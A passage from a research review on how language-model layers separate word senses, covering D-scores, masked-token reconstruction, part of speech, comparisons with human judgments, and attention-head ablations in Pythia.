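The English D-scores fit this explanation. The three DeBERTa models peak at 42% to 50% of their depth, and the seven encoders trained on masked words peak at 58% to 100%. In Chinese, however, the two groups overlap, with DeBERTa peaking at 63% to 92% and the others at 63% to 100%. According to the paper's text, DeBERTa tends to do best in higher layers in both languages, but the paper's table contradicts this for English.

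ELECTRA is also evidence against the idea that training on replaced tokens is enough to cause a collapse at the last layer. It is trained this way too, but in the SemCor results of Teglia and colleagues, it lost only about 3 points between its peak and the last layer, compared with 16 for DeBERTa. Other differences between DeBERTa and the other encoders, including how its attention handles word positions, may contribute to its larger drop.

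### Rebuilding the masked token

*The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* (Voita, Sennrich and Titov, 2019) examines in more detail how the training task affects the layers. It compares 6-layer transformers with the same architecture, data and starting weights, one trained to predict masked words, one to predict the next word from left to right, and one to translate. The researchers repeated the experiment with other datasets and starting weights and found the same pattern.

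Researchers measured how much each layer's hidden states reveal about the input token. They collected 5 million hidden states of the 1,000 most frequent tokens, sorted them into 10,000 clusters at each layer, and calculated the mutual information between cluster and token, or how much knowing a state's cluster reduces uncertainty about its input token.

In the left-to-right model, information about the token's identity declined steadily with depth. In the masked-word model, it declined at first but recovered in the top two layers. A second test, which checked whether a hidden state's nearest neighbours belonged to the same word, gave very similar curves. Voita and colleagues describe two stages in the masked-word model, in which the lower layers mix in context and lose part of the token's identity, and the top layers then reconstruct it.

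The study suggests a prediction about word senses, though it did not measure them. All uses of "bank" have the same token identity, so if the top layers of a masked-word model rebuild that identity, uses in different senses should become more alike in those layers. Sense separation should therefore rise and then fall from the bottom layer to the top.

The evidence that rebuilding the masked token causes the late decline is mixed. The decline in ALBERT fits this explanation, as does a small example from Loureiro and colleagues, who compared the word "square" in "The square was absolutely crowded" with three of its senses at each layer of the largest ALBERT. The pattern of similarities in the final layers resembled the pattern in the first layers more than that in the middle ones. BERT and RoBERTa were also trained to predict masked words, and their nearest-centroid scores drop a little at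 the last layer, but their fit to the Spanish ratings levels off without a clear fall. Rebuilding the token may contribute to the decline in ALBERT, but it can't explain why the decline is so much weaker in BERT and RoBERTa.

Another difficulty is that, by Ait Hou and Hwa's measure, the influence of word form more than doubled in the upper layers of ELECTRA, which doesn't have to predict words, while in BERT it was lowest at the last layer. These results don't support the account, but they don't refute it either, because they describe activations inside the feed-forward step.

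The token's identity and its sense are also different kinds of information, so a hidden state can gain information about one without losing information about the other.

### Decoders with the same objective

The results of Voita and colleagues leave open whether later layers of a left-to-right model discard the sense of the current word along with its identity or keep the sense. They might keep it because the next word often depends on it. For example, "account" is much more likely to follow "bank" when "bank" has its financial sense.

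The English D-scores of GPT-2 Large and GPT-2 XL peak at the last layer, while Llama's peak in the first quarter of the network and Qwen's in the first 40%. All of these models learned to predict the next token, so this objective alone does not determine the shape of the curve.

In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) used the hidden states of each layer to represent whole texts in 32 tasks, such as classification and clustering. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last, with average gains of 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle. They argue that the training objective is the main cause of this pattern.

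They also measured how widely the token vectors in a text spread out at each layer:

S = −Σ p_i ln p_i

Here p_i is the share of the vectors' total squared length that lies along direction i, with the directions chosen as in the singular-value measure of anisotropy. S is 0 if all the vectors lie along one line and ln 100, or about 4.6, if they spread equally over 100 perpendicular directions. In Pythia, S dropped sharply in the middle layers, and the drop was deeper in larger versions. In BERT, S stayed high throughout. An image model that predicts patches one after another showed the same dip as Pythia, but four image models with other objectives did not. Skean and colleagues conclude that step-by-step prediction causes the compression.

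There are two reasons not to apply this conclusion to word senses. First, the dip may come largely from the first token's enormous vector, to which Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues traced much of the mid-layer peak in anisotropy. If so, the dip is weak evidence about the distance between two uses of "bank" later in a sentence. Second, the comparison included Mamba, a different type of network that also predicts text from left to right, and its curve was flatter than Pythia's. Left-to-right prediction may contribute to the dip, but it does not seem to be sufficient.

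The layers that work best for whole texts are often near the middle of the network, whereas the English D-score peaks early in Llama and at the end in the larger GPT-2 models.

A comparison of next-word predictions shows how much two decoders can differ internally even when their outputs are similar. *surprisal is Not a Theory* (Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues, 2026) applied the logit lens to Pythia-160M, GPT-2 Small and RoBERTa-base. This technique applies a model's output step to the hidden states at each layer to show what the model would predict if it stopped there. The study compared these predictions with the words that people chose to complete about 3,000 sentences.

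The probabilities from Pythia and GPT-2 had a correlation of 0.92 at the last layer. But the probability of the words people chose rose gradually through Pythia's layers, whereas in GPT-2 most of the change came in a jump at the last layer. RoBERTa, an encoder, had a similar jump. The share of top predictions that were real words started very low in Pythia and then rose to a plateau, stayed fairly high in GPT-2 until a dip just before the end, and dropped in the middle layers of RoBERTa.

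Buxó-Lugo and colleagues suggest that one reason is how the models convert between tokens and vectors. GPT-2 and RoBERTa use the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and to turn the final vectors into token scores, while Pythia uses two separately learned matrices. The logit lens is therefore likely to produce real words from the early layers of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, because their input vectors already suit the output matrix. Pythia's early layers may contain similar information in a form that its output matrix cannot decode.

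This study concerns next-word prediction, not the sense of the current word. Even so, it shows that a design choice can make an encoder resemble a decoder and make two decoders differ, which grouping models only by family would miss.

### Shared weights, model size and training language

ALBERT and BERT both train on masked words, so ALBERT's shared weights are a plausible cause of its decline. BERT's last layer can specialize in preparing the prediction. ALBERT uses the same weights in every layer, so its change from representing the context to predicting a word might have to begin sooner. None of the studies discussed here tests this directly. A direct test would train two models that differ only in whether their layers share weights, then compare their curves.

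The size of the drop also varies within ALBERT. On the standard disambiguation test, Loureiro and colleagues found that the score fell from the second-to-last layer to the last by 4.7 points in the 24-layer ALBERT XL and 4.3 points in the 12-layer XXL. It fell by only 0.4 points in the Large version and rose by 1 point in the Base version. All four versions share weights across layers, so sharing alone doesn't determine how the score changes at the last layer.

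Model size has no consistent effect on the position of the peak. In English, the peak moves from 75% of the depth in GPT-2 Small to 100% in GPT-2 XL, but from 25% to 19% as Llama grows from 1 to 8 billion parameters. Part of the drop in Llama comes from measuring position as a percentage of depth. The 3-billion and 8-billion versions both peak at layer 6, but the percentage is lower for the 8-billion version because it has four more layers.

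Size has a clearer effect on how well a model's best layer matches human ratings, at least in English encoders. Rivière and colleagues estimated that R² for the RAW-C ratings rises by about 0.2 for every tenfold increase in parameters. In Spanish, the relation appeared only when the sentences ended with a full stop. The Spanish ALBERT models, which offer the best-controlled comparison, improved from the smallest to the second smallest but not consistently after that. The benefit of size is also uneven for D-scores. The larger BERT and DeBERTa models did slightly better in English, but Llama's 3-billion and 8-billion versions scored the same, and the smallest of the three Qwen models scored highest.

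Training data matters for Chinese. Ma and colleagues found lower D-scores in Chinese than in English in all 18 models they tested in both languages. The average gap across layers was 13.7 degrees in deberta-v3-base, which was trained mainly on English, and only 2.4 degrees in the multilingual xlm-roberta-base. The two best models in Chinese, mdeberta-v3-base and bert-base-chinese, both had substantial Chinese training data.

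The same data may also make the peaks more stable across languages. Qwen, multilingual BERT and XLM-RoBERTa all learned from a good deal of Chinese, and their peaks differ by at most 9 percentage points between the two languages. The peaks of Llama and the larger GPT-2 models differ much more. The one clear exception is mdeberta-v3-base, which is multilingual but peaks at 50% in English and 92% in Chinese.

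Training language can't explain all the differences between models, however. The English versions of RoBERTa and DeBERTa-v3-base were trained on the same data, yet their D-scores in Chinese are 1.0 and 6.5. Tokenization may be part of the reason, since RoBERTa and GPT-2 can split a Chinese character into several fragments. The Chinese and English tests also used different words, and sentences generated by different models, so comparing their results doesn't isolate the effect of language.

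### Encoders, decoders and later cues

The encoder deberta-v3-large has the highest English D-score, at 25.3 degrees. The decoder Llama-3.1-8B scores only 16.9 degrees, although it has about 18 times as many parameters. Ma and colleagues take this as evidence that encoders represent homonyms better than much larger decoders because encoders can use the context on both sides of a word.

The sentences also give encoders a simpler advantage, because encoders can use the words that come after the homonym. In "The lean wolves hunted in packs", one of the published examples, a decoder's hidden state at "lean" can reflect only "The lean", while an encoder's can also reflect "wolves" and everything after it. The decoder may therefore score lower because it has less information, not because it is worse at using it. Earlier words help in many of the examples. In "She likes to lean against the old oak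 tree", the word "to" already shows that "lean" is a verb. But half of the homonyms have two meanings with the same part of speech, and grammar alone is less likely to distinguish those.

The published Chinese examples include a more extreme case. The word *shàngrèn* can mean "take office" or "previous holder of an office". It begins 6 of its 20 sentences, 2 with the first meaning and 4 with the second. If the tokenizer treats the word the same way each time, a decoder has the same hidden state for it in all six sentences at every layer, so 8 of the 100 different-sense pairs have zero distance between them.

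Later cues are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because encoders do not consistently outperform decoders in these results. Only five of the ten encoders tested in English have a higher peak D-score than the best decoder. The two RoBERTa models, the two XLM-RoBERTa models and multilingual BERT all score below Llama-3.1-8B, even though they can use the whole sentence. Differences in anisotropy could also affect the comparison.

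To separate these explanations, researchers could calculate D-scores only for sentences in which the cue comes before the homonym. They could also give the decoder each sentence twice, as Liu and colleagues did. This would probably narrow the gap between DeBERTa and Llama, since repetition raised Llama 2's accuracy on Word-in-Context.

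## Part of speech, unrelated meanings and related senses

A layer-by-layer curve averages over many words, which may not all behave alike. "Fly" the insect and "fly" the action differ in part of speech as well as meaning. The two meanings of "bank" are unrelated but both nouns, while the two senses of "lamb" are nouns with related meanings. If these cases separate at different depths, the curve depends partly on how many of each kind the researcher included.

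### Nouns and verbs

In the D-score study by Ma and colleagues, half of the homonyms have two meanings with the same part of speech, like "bank", and the other half have meanings with different parts of speech, like "fly". The average D-score was higher for the second group at almost every layer, which means the models separated the meanings of those homonyms more. The paper's conclusion states the opposite, but this appears to be a slip because it contradicts the paper's own results.

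To find the layer where part of speech matters most, they used the t-ratio, which is the difference between the two groups divided by its standard error. Their regression assumes equal variance across layers, and each group has 50 words, so the standard error should be the same at every layer of a given model. The layer with the largest t-ratio is then also the layer where the two groups differ by the most degrees.

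In English, the effect of part of speech peaked at an earlier layer than the overall D-score in 12 of 20 models, at the same layer in seven, and one layer later in bert-base-uncased. It peaked 16 layers earlier in RoBERTa Large (layer 5 against layer 21) and three layers earlier in the two larger Llama models (layer 3 against layer 6), but never more than one layer earlier in GPT-2. The Chinese results were less consistent, with the effect peaking earlier in 12 of 19 models, at the same layer in two, and later in five. In four of the Chinese comparisons, the effect did not vary significantly between layers, so the position of its peak means little.

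Ma and colleagues suggest that the models rely on part of speech in lower layers and add other information in higher ones. This is plausible because a neighbouring word often reveals the part of speech, as "to" does in "to lean", while the cue to the meaning may be further away.

However, the advantage may have little to do with meaning. The noun "walk" and the verb "walk" mean nearly the same thing, but their hidden states probably differ because the words have different grammatical roles. The D-score would count that difference as disambiguation, since a baseline of random words does not remove it. Researchers could estimate the size of this effect by comparing D-scores for words like "walk" with those for words like "fly".

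The advantage was also much clearer in English than in Chinese. Ma and colleagues suggest this is because English marks parts of speech with endings, such as the past tense "-ed", while Chinese does not. But they kept every English homonym in its base form, without such endings. Surrounding words like "the" and "to" could still have made the part of speech easier to identify in English.

### Chinese homonyms in people and models

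The same research group then compared models with people. In *Context and POS in Action*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025) chose 64 Chinese homonyms. Half have meanings that share a part of speech, and half have one noun meaning and one verb meaning. For each homonym, they wrote eight pairs of sentences, four in which the word keeps the same meaning and four in which its meaning changes. Two pairs in each group of four use nearly identical sentences. For example, *fěnsī* can mean "fans" or "vermicelli", and in one pair, the experts are surprised by excited *fěnsī* in the first sentence and by expired *fěnsī* in the second.

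People rated how similar the word's meanings were on a scale from 1 to 7. The models received similar instructions as a prompt, and the researchers compared the total probability each model gave to high ratings with the total it gave to low ratings. The 55 people in the analysis were correct 86.9% of the time, compared with 68.9% for the best model, Qwen3-8B-Base. The human figure excludes five people who scored below 70%, but including them would lower it by only a few points. A bigger problem is that several models gave all 512 pairs the same rating, so the rating format may have hidden some distinctions they could make. None of the models had more than about 8 billion parameters, and much stronger ones now exist.

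The similarity of the sentences affected people and models in the same way. When the word kept its meaning, nearly identical sentences made people faster and raised the probability the models gave to correct answers. When the meaning changed, nearly identical sentences had the opposite effect.

When the meanings differed but the sentences were nearly identical, people took about 7% longer to respond if the part of speech differed too. (The direction of this effect comes from the paper's text, because the appendix lists all differences as positive.) Qwen3-8B-Base showed no such effect, though part of speech weakly influenced its answers when the meaning stayed the same. Xie and colleagues conclude that only people use part of speech to resolve homonyms, which may help explain their higher accuracy. However, the slower responses show only that part of speech affected people, which doesn't establish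 that it helped them.

These results are compatible with the D-scores, because a model's hidden states can separate nouns from verbs without this affecting the rating the model gives when prompted.

Xie and colleagues also tested, for each layer of two Qwen3 models, whether the angular similarity between the homonym's two hidden-state vectors improved predictions of people's response times. It did after layer 19 of 36, most strongly in the late middle layers. The test measures only how much the predictions improve, not whether greater similarity goes with faster or slower responses. One would expect similar vectors to go with faster responses when the meanings match and slower ones when they differ.

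Some of the sentences are also unsuitable for a decoder because the cue comes after the homonym. For example, *fēnghuà* can mean "public morals" or "weathering", and both sentences in one pair begin with the Chinese for "a region's *fēnghuà*".

### Brain activity, response times and vector distances

Ma and colleagues contrast their part-of-speech result with research on people. They cite *Effects of representational distance between meanings on the neural correlates*, by Grindrod, Garnett and colleagues, as finding more brain activation for homonyms whose meanings differ in part of speech. Xie and colleagues describe the study the same way in their literature review, but in their introduction they describe it as finding more activation when the meanings share a part of speech. In the review, they also cite a behavioural study in which people recognized homonyms with two noun meanings more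 slowly than homonyms with a noun and a verb meaning. The evidence from people is therefore less clear than the contrast suggests.

The comparison would be doubtful even if the human evidence were clear. Grindrod and colleagues used a lexical decision task, in which people see a string of letters and decide whether it is a word. The words appeared without a sentence to indicate which meaning was intended, whereas the D-score compares uses of a word in sentences that do indicate it. The measures also differ, because average activation reflects how strongly a brain region responds and the D-score reflects how different two patterns are. A homonym could take a reader more effort and still produce two clearly distinct patterns.

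*Barking up the right tree* (Hoffman and Tamm, 2020) measured both average activation and patterns of brain activity in the same people. Participants in a brain scanner saw "bark" after either "tree" or "dog", along with similar pairs for four other homonyms. The researchers trained a classifier to identify which meaning the first word had suggested from the pattern of activity in a region. It succeeded in the ventral anterior temporal lobe, a region associated with word meaning, although average activation there was no higher for homonyms than for unambiguous words. Pattern classification is closer to the D-score than average activation is. A fairer comparison would apply it to both kinds of homonym, with a context that selects one meaning.

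Response times and vector distances measure different things, but researchers can still test whether one predicts the other. In *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025) tested 20 open models in six domains and found that changes across layers improved predictions of human processing compared with the final layer alone. They also found that larger models were not always more human-like.

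Studies of reading suggest that different layers best predict different measures of reading. Tsipidi, Kiegeland and colleagues (2026), in *Probing for Reading Times*, compared hidden states with surprisal, which is how improbable a word is given the text before it. Hidden states from early layers better predicted how long readers first looked at a word, while surprisal better predicted total reading time. The best predictor varied a lot between languages. *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* (2025) reports a related pattern for next-word predictions taken from each layer. Predictions from early layers corresponded more closely to gaze durations, and those from later layers to the slower Maze task, in which people choose between two possible next words. These results concern reading in general, so they do not show whether the layer where a model separates two senses corresponds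 to when a reader does.

### Homonyms and polysemes

Three earlier studies compared unrelated meanings with related senses in BERT. In *Contextualized Word Embeddings Encode Aspects of Human-Like Word Sense Knowledge* (Nair, Srinivasan and Meylan, 2020), people arranged the senses of 32 words on a screen, placing related senses closer together. The study compared only senses with the same part of speech, because the researchers expected BERT to separate nouns from verbs easily.

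They summed BERT's last four layers, calculated a centroid for each sense and measured the cosine distances between centroids. The resulting similarities had a rank correlation of 0.565 with the human arrangements. People and BERT both placed unrelated meanings farther apart than related senses. A trained classifier had an F1 score of 0.992 when distinguishing unrelated meanings, but only 0.752 for related senses. The rate at which it confused two senses matched human judgments better than cosine similarity did, with a correlation of 0.649 compared with 0.518 on the same words.

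*Patterns of Lexical Ambiguity in Contextualised Language Models* (Haber and Poesio, 2021) examines 28 polysemous nouns, some of which also have an unrelated meaning. "Newspaper", for example, can refer to an organization, an object or its content. People rated how similar a word's meanings were in two sentences. They also rated how acceptable a sentence was when it combined both uses, as in "The newspaper fired its editor in chief and was sued for defamation." The table gives average ratings on a scale from 0 to 1 and cosine similarities computed from the sum of BERT Large's last four layers.

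| Two uses of a word | Rated similarity | Acceptability when combined | BERT Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same sense | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Related senses | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| Unrelated meanings | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.64 |

BERT's similarities cover a narrower range than the human ratings, but their relative spacing is similar. Related senses are 22% of the way from the same sense to unrelated meanings in the human ratings, and 17% of the way in BERT Large.

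BERT Large's similarities correlated with the human ratings at 0.69. In an earlier, smaller dataset, Haber and Poesio found a correlation of only 0.21 for the smaller BERT Base. They attribute the improvement partly to the added homonyms, whose low ratings make a good fit easier. BERT Large was less reliable among related senses. When the researchers clustered its vectors for "newspaper", the organization and the object were in separate groups, but the two uses that referred to content were split between those groups.

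Every sentence in this dataset begins with "The" and the target word, so the words that indicate its sense always come after it. A decoder's vector for a word depends only on that word and the ones before it. GPT-2 therefore produced identical vectors for a word in all its contexts, and Haber and Poesio excluded it for this reason.

Wilson and Marantz, in *Contextual Embeddings Can Distinguish Homonymy from Polysemy in a Human-Like Way*, started from the psychological finding that people recognize words with many related senses faster than other words. Some studies also find that people recognize words with several unrelated meanings more slowly. *Metaphor Is Between Metonymy and Homonymy* describes a brain response, about 350 milliseconds after a word appears, that similarly comes earlier for words with many senses and later for homonyms.

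To see whether BERT could reproduce this difference, Wilson and Marantz took up to 1,000 uses of each of 182 words from Wikipedia. For each use, they averaged the hidden states across all of BERT's layers and reduced the resulting vector to two dimensions. They then grouped each word's points automatically and counted the groups as its senses. A second round of grouping gave the number of meanings. People responded faster to words with more senses and slower to words with more meanings.

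However, the counts are hard to accept as counts of meanings. The method found eight meanings for "lung" but only one for "cricket", which can be an insect or a sport. The groups probably reflect topics, fixed phrases and proper names as well as meanings.

None of these studies shows how the separation develops from layer to layer, because each combined several layers into one vector. Wilson and Marantz left the choice of layer to future work. The other two studies summed the last four layers, which probably did little harm, since Loureiro and colleagues later found that in BERT Large this sum worked almost as well as a weighted combination of all layers. Later studies correct for anisotropy, which these three did not.

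The larger final distance between unrelated meanings therefore doesn't show whether they separate at an earlier layer than related senses. Scott and colleagues found that homonyms and polysemes behaved alike in three decoders.

### Graded senses and the moment of disambiguation

The layer at which a model separates two senses depends on how large a difference counts as separation. Suppose the gap in similarity between same-sense and different-sense uses grows at the same rate for all words, reaching 20% of its final size at layer 2, 50% at layer 4, 80% at layer 6 and 100% at layer 8. The final gaps in this example, from the BERT Large column in the table, are 0.24 for unrelated meanings and 0.04 for related senses.

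With a threshold of 0.03, the unrelated meanings separate by layer 2, where their gap is 0.048. The related senses do not pass the threshold until layer 6, where their gap is 0.032. The two curves have the same shape, so this delay is not evidence that the model processes related senses later. If the threshold is half of each final gap, both separate at layer 4. This avoids the problem but treats a tiny final gap as being as important as a large one.

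A polysemous word may have no single correct sense in a given sentence. In "The newspaper got wet from the rain and wasn't very interesting," the word "newspaper" refers to both an object and its content. Haber and Poesio note that readers may understand such sentences well enough without choosing between the senses. If so, a hidden state that stays between the two senses is not evidence that disambiguation is incomplete.

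Cases of polysemy also vary widely. Haber and Poesio chose nouns whose senses are linked by a regular association, such as an animal and its meat, and people rated most of these senses as quite similar. The ratings for polysemous words in RAW-C were spread much more evenly. Haber and Poesio attribute this partly to the metaphorical senses in RAW-C and partly to compounds such as "traffic cone". One curve for all polysemous words would average over these differences too.

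### Frequency, concreteness and other word features

Studies can also trace meaning across layers by finding the layers where particular features of a word become readable. In *Where meaning lives*, Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026) examined 58 features in five encoders and five decoders, the largest with 32 billion parameters. The features include how often a word occurs, how concrete it is and how positive or negative it seems to people. For each feature and layer, the researchers trained a linear probe to predict the feature's value for words the probe had not seen.

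They obtained each word's vector in three ways: by giving the model the word alone, by placing it in the question "What is the meaning of the word [word]?", and by averaging its hidden states over 50 sentences from the web. Both methods with context made every feature easier to read than the word alone did, and averaging worked best. Words alone gave more uneven curves with later peaks, while words in context gave flatter curves, with the score staying at 80% to 90% of its maximum through much of the network. The choice of method mattered about as much as the choice of model.

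The order of the features was more stable. Frequency and similar properties were most readable in earlier layers, and concreteness and emotional value in later ones. To compare models, Tikhomirova and Wulff calculated the average depth at which each feature was readable, giving more weight to layers where the probe did better. The resulting orders correlated above 0.30 for every pair of models when the vectors were averaged over sentences, and above 0.70 for some pairs of two encoders or two decoders.

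Measured by selectivity, the final layer was not the best for any feature in any model. Selectivity here is the probe's R² minus the R² of a probe trained on shuffled values. Because the test words are new, memorizing words cannot help with the shuffled values, as it could in Hewitt and Liang's control task. The control R² was always negative, as low as −0.58, so subtracting it raised the score. If two layers both have an R² of 0.50 on the real feature, but control values of −0.05 and −0.30, their selectivities are 0.55 and 0.80. The second layer scores higher only because its probe overfitted the shuffled values more.

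This especially affects the encoders. Their best layer was in the last fifth of the network in only 7% of cases when measured by selectivity, but in 30% when measured by ordinary R². For the decoders, the figure was below 1% by both measures, so the evidence for a decline near the output is stronger in decoders.

These features describe whole words rather than individual senses. "Bat" has a single concreteness rating for both the animal and the club, and averaging over 50 sentences mixes whatever senses occur in them. The order of the features therefore does not show when a model separates the senses of "bat". Testing that would require separate ratings for each sense and hidden states from sentences that make the sense clear.

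## How attention brings the disambiguating context to the word

A layer-wise curve shows how far apart the uses of a word are at each layer, but not which parts of the network separate them. For "lamb", the first difference has to come from attention, because only attention moves information between positions. Researchers can therefore search for the attention heads that bring information from "marinated" to "lamb", disable them, and measure how much of the separation disappears.

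### From "marinated" to "lamb"

A head's query and key matrices set the weight of each token, and its value and output matrices determine what it copies. For each token j that "lamb" can draw on, the head computes a score s_j from the query of "lamb" and the key of that token. It then converts the scores into weights:

A_j = exp(s_j) / Σ_k exp(s_k)

Suppose each word of "She liked the marinated lamb" is one token, and a head in the first layer gives "marinated" a score of 2.5 and the other four words a score of 0. The weight on "marinated" is 12.2/16.2, or 0.75, and each of the other words gets 0.06. If "friendly" also scores 2.5 in the other sentence, "She", "liked", "the" and "lamb" contribute the same to the head's result in both sentences. The two results therefore differ by 0.75 × (v_marinated − v_friendly), which the output matrix converts into a change in the residual stream.

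Even a large attention weight on the cue does almost nothing to separate the two senses of "lamb" if the head's value and output matrices turn "marinated" and "friendly" into nearly the same vector.

### Model size and training time in Pythia

Rivière and Trott searched for such heads in Pythia, a family of decoders with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same text. Pythia's developers also released checkpoints, which are copies of each model saved during training, so researchers can see when an ability appears and which heads change at the same time.

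Rivière and Trott measured disambiguation by calculating how well each layer's cosine distances fitted the human ratings of 504 RAW-C noun pairs. At the best layer, R² was 0.15 in the 14M model, 0.524 in the 410M model and 0.598 in the 6.9B model, compared with 0.64 for people. The 12B model did slightly worse than the 6.9B model, at about 0.57.

On average, R² rose by 0.16 for every tenfold increase in parameters, but most of the gain came among the smaller models. The rise per tenfold increase was about 0.25 between 14M and 410M parameters, but only 0.06 between 410M and 6.9B.

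R² also improved unevenly during training, with jumps at around steps 1,000 and 2,000 of 143,000, when the models had processed 2.1 and 4.2 billion tokens. The 14M model was close to its final score by step 2,000, after 1.4% of its training, while the larger models kept improving well after that. Nine more versions of the 14M model, each with different random starting weights, improved at similar times.

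These jumps may not be specific to ambiguity. Over the same period, the 14M models learned to give "wooden beam" a higher probability than "beam wooden". This preference predicted R² better than training time did. The models may have been learning more generally how modifiers combine with nouns, which would help with "marinated lamb" because the cue, "marinated", is a modifier.

### Heads that attend to the cue

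The 14M model has six layers with four heads each. For every head and checkpoint, Rivière and Trott measured the attention weight from the ambiguous noun to its cue. Two heads in layer 3, labeled 3.1 and 3.2, stood out. By the end of training, head 3.2 gave the cue an average weight of 0.76, which was 3.7 standard deviations above the mean for the model's heads. Layer 3 also best matched the human ratings.

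The attention of both heads rose along with R², and changes in some heads accounted for as much as 77% of the variation in R² over training. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because much else in the model changes sharply between steps 1,000 and 2,000, and anything that rises then will correlate with R².

The 410M model has 384 heads in 24 layers. Most of the heads that attended unusually strongly to the cue were in layers 1 to 4, and a few were in layers 22 to 24.

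In RAW-C, the cue always comes immediately before the noun, so a head that always attends to the previous word would look like a disambiguation head. Rivière and Trott first checked whether each head gave the cue more weight than it usually gave the previous word. Heads 3.1 and 3.2 both did at some checkpoints, but only 3.2 still did at the end of training. In the 410M model, 11 heads passed this test.

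They then moved the cue away from the noun, as in "friendly sort of lamb". Head 3.1 still attended to "friendly", but head 3.2, the strongest candidate in the small model, now attended mainly to "of", so it seems to depend largely on position. Several heads in the 410M model still attended to the cue, including some in layers 1, 6 and 24.

In a third test, the cue was a verb ("He polished the case" or "He filed the case") or the subject of the sentence ("The glass was broken" or "The promise was broken"). In the 14M model, almost entirely different heads attended to the verb cues and the noun cues, and most of these heads were in layer 6. In the 410M model, a few heads in layers 1, 4 and 6 attended to the cue whether it was a verb or a noun.

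These tests suggest that the larger model has heads with a more general function, but they don't show that this function is disambiguation. The same heads might attend to "marinated" just as strongly in "marinated pork", where the noun is unambiguous. Rivière and Trott leave that comparison to future work.

### Disabling the heads

Attention weights alone can't show that a model needs a head, so Rivière and Trott also ran ablations, which disable part of a network. They either set a head's query and key matrices to zero or reset them to their values from training step 1, when the head had learned almost nothing. They compared the results with those from ablating other heads in the same layers.

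Setting the matrices to zero leaves the head in place but makes all its scores equal, apart from the effect of any bias terms, so the head spreads its weight evenly. In a five-token sentence, "marinated" still gets a weight of 0.2, and the head still copies some information from it. The ablation may therefore understate how much the head contributes.

In the 14M model, zeroing heads 3.1 and 3.2 lowered R² at layer 3 by 0.03 more than zeroing the control heads did. As a share of the intact model's R², the extra loss was 21 percentage points. With the matrices from step 1, the extra losses were 0.05 and 33 percentage points. The damage was greatest at layer 3, where the two heads are.

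Ablating head 3.1 did more damage early in training, and ablating head 3.2 did more later on. Rivière and Trott call this "passing the baton". A head's importance in the finished model can therefore be a poor guide to its role in learning.

For the 410M model, the six heads with the best combined scores from the earlier tests were ablated. Three are in layer 1, and the others are in layers 2, 4 and 6. Averaged across layers, ablating these heads lowered R² by only 0.001 more than ablating the control heads. This difference appeared mainly in the first twelve layers and was gone at layer 24, which best matched the human ratings.

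Rivière and Trott suggest that the larger model has redundant heads, so others can compensate when one is disabled. This is plausible, especially since they describe ablating heads individually, and one head is about 4% of the heads in the 14M model but only 0.3% in the 410M model. Ablating all the candidate heads together would be a stronger test of redundancy.

The late heads are another possible explanation. All six ablated heads are in the first quarter of the network, but the 410M model also has heads in layers 23 and 24 that attend to the cue. If the early heads do not bring enough information from "marinated", these late heads could still add it before the final measurement. The ablations do not distinguish this explanation from redundancy among the early heads.

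The gap between the early candidate heads and the best match at layer 24 therefore has more than one possible cause. Later layers may rework information that arrived early into a form that cosine distance captures better, bring in more information from the cue, or do both.

The location of the heads also varies between models with the same architecture and data, depending on their random starting weights. In roughly half of the nine additional 14M models, the head with the strongest attention to the cue was in layer 3, and in the others it was in layer 4. A study of a single model therefore can't establish that disambiguation always happens in a particular layer of that architecture.

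### Limits of attention scores

Stronger attention to the cue can go with worse disambiguation. Trott and Rivière (2026), in *Capacity Constraints and the Multilingual Penalty for Lexical Disambiguation*, compared 24 English, Spanish and multilingual encoders to find out why the multilingual ones match human ratings less well. After they accounted for model size, layer depth, anisotropy and the splitting of words into several tokens, stronger attention to the cue went with a lower R², although they had expected it to improve the match.

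They suggest that spreading attention over several heads may work better, or that the strongest head in each layer is a poor measure of attention to the cue. The regression may also contribute to the result. Its measure of attention accumulates from the first layer to the layer under test, so it can only grow with depth, which is also a predictor. This overlap makes the sign of either one's coefficient hard to interpret.

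*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) points out that a single head can have several functions, so a loss after ablation shows that the head matters without showing what it does. The losses in the 14M model could partly reflect damage to other processing of modifiers and nouns.

### Attention and feed-forward steps

Another approach is to compare the attention and feed-forward steps within each layer. As noted above, Vijayakumar and colleagues found that a word's senses in BERT were least alike in the output of attention. Their earlier paper, *Where exactly does contextualization in a PLM happen?* (2023), also studied ambiguous words in the 12-layer BERT, so the two papers don't show whether other models behave the same way.

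In short sentences such as "The newspaper fired its editor in chief", where the ambiguous word always comes second, the senses moved apart mainly in the upper layers. In longer sentences from news and Wikipedia, the feed-forward activations differed most in the lower layers. Both comparisons used only pairs with different senses, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the sense and how much from other changes in context.

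Vijayakumar and colleagues also trained linear probes to identify senses from each step of each layer. With the short sentences, the middle and upper layers gave the best results. But there were only 58 short sentences, and the researchers held out a fifth for testing, so one extra error would lower the accuracy by about 8 percentage points.

The probes did very poorly on a set of 228 longer sentences, which had only one sentence per sense. Unless different words shared sense labels, a sense in the test data would have had no example in the training data, so no probe could have learned to identify it. On a much larger set, the probes were about equally accurate at every step. The probing results therefore give no firm reason to prefer one step over another. The paper also cautions against generalizing from one sentence length or word position to another.

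Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) reach a more definite conclusion about attention in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to describe a model's activations with a few active features. The researchers trained one on each step of layer 4 in GPT-2 Small, then used sentence pairs from Word-in-Context to check which feature was most active for a word in each sentence.

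When a word was used in two different senses, its strongest feature differed between the uses more often in the attention output than in the feed-forward output or the residual stream. Minegishi and colleagues conclude that attention helps to distinguish the senses. However, the attention features did worse on the F1 score, which also reflects whether uses in the same sense share a feature. In the paper's control, features that activate at random get the best possible score for differing between senses, because they differ between almost any two sentences. The attention features could therefore separate senses well, or they could just vary more.

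They also found that features differed between senses more often from about layer 6 onwards. The same problem affects this result, since the autoencoders reproduced the activations less accurately in deeper layers.

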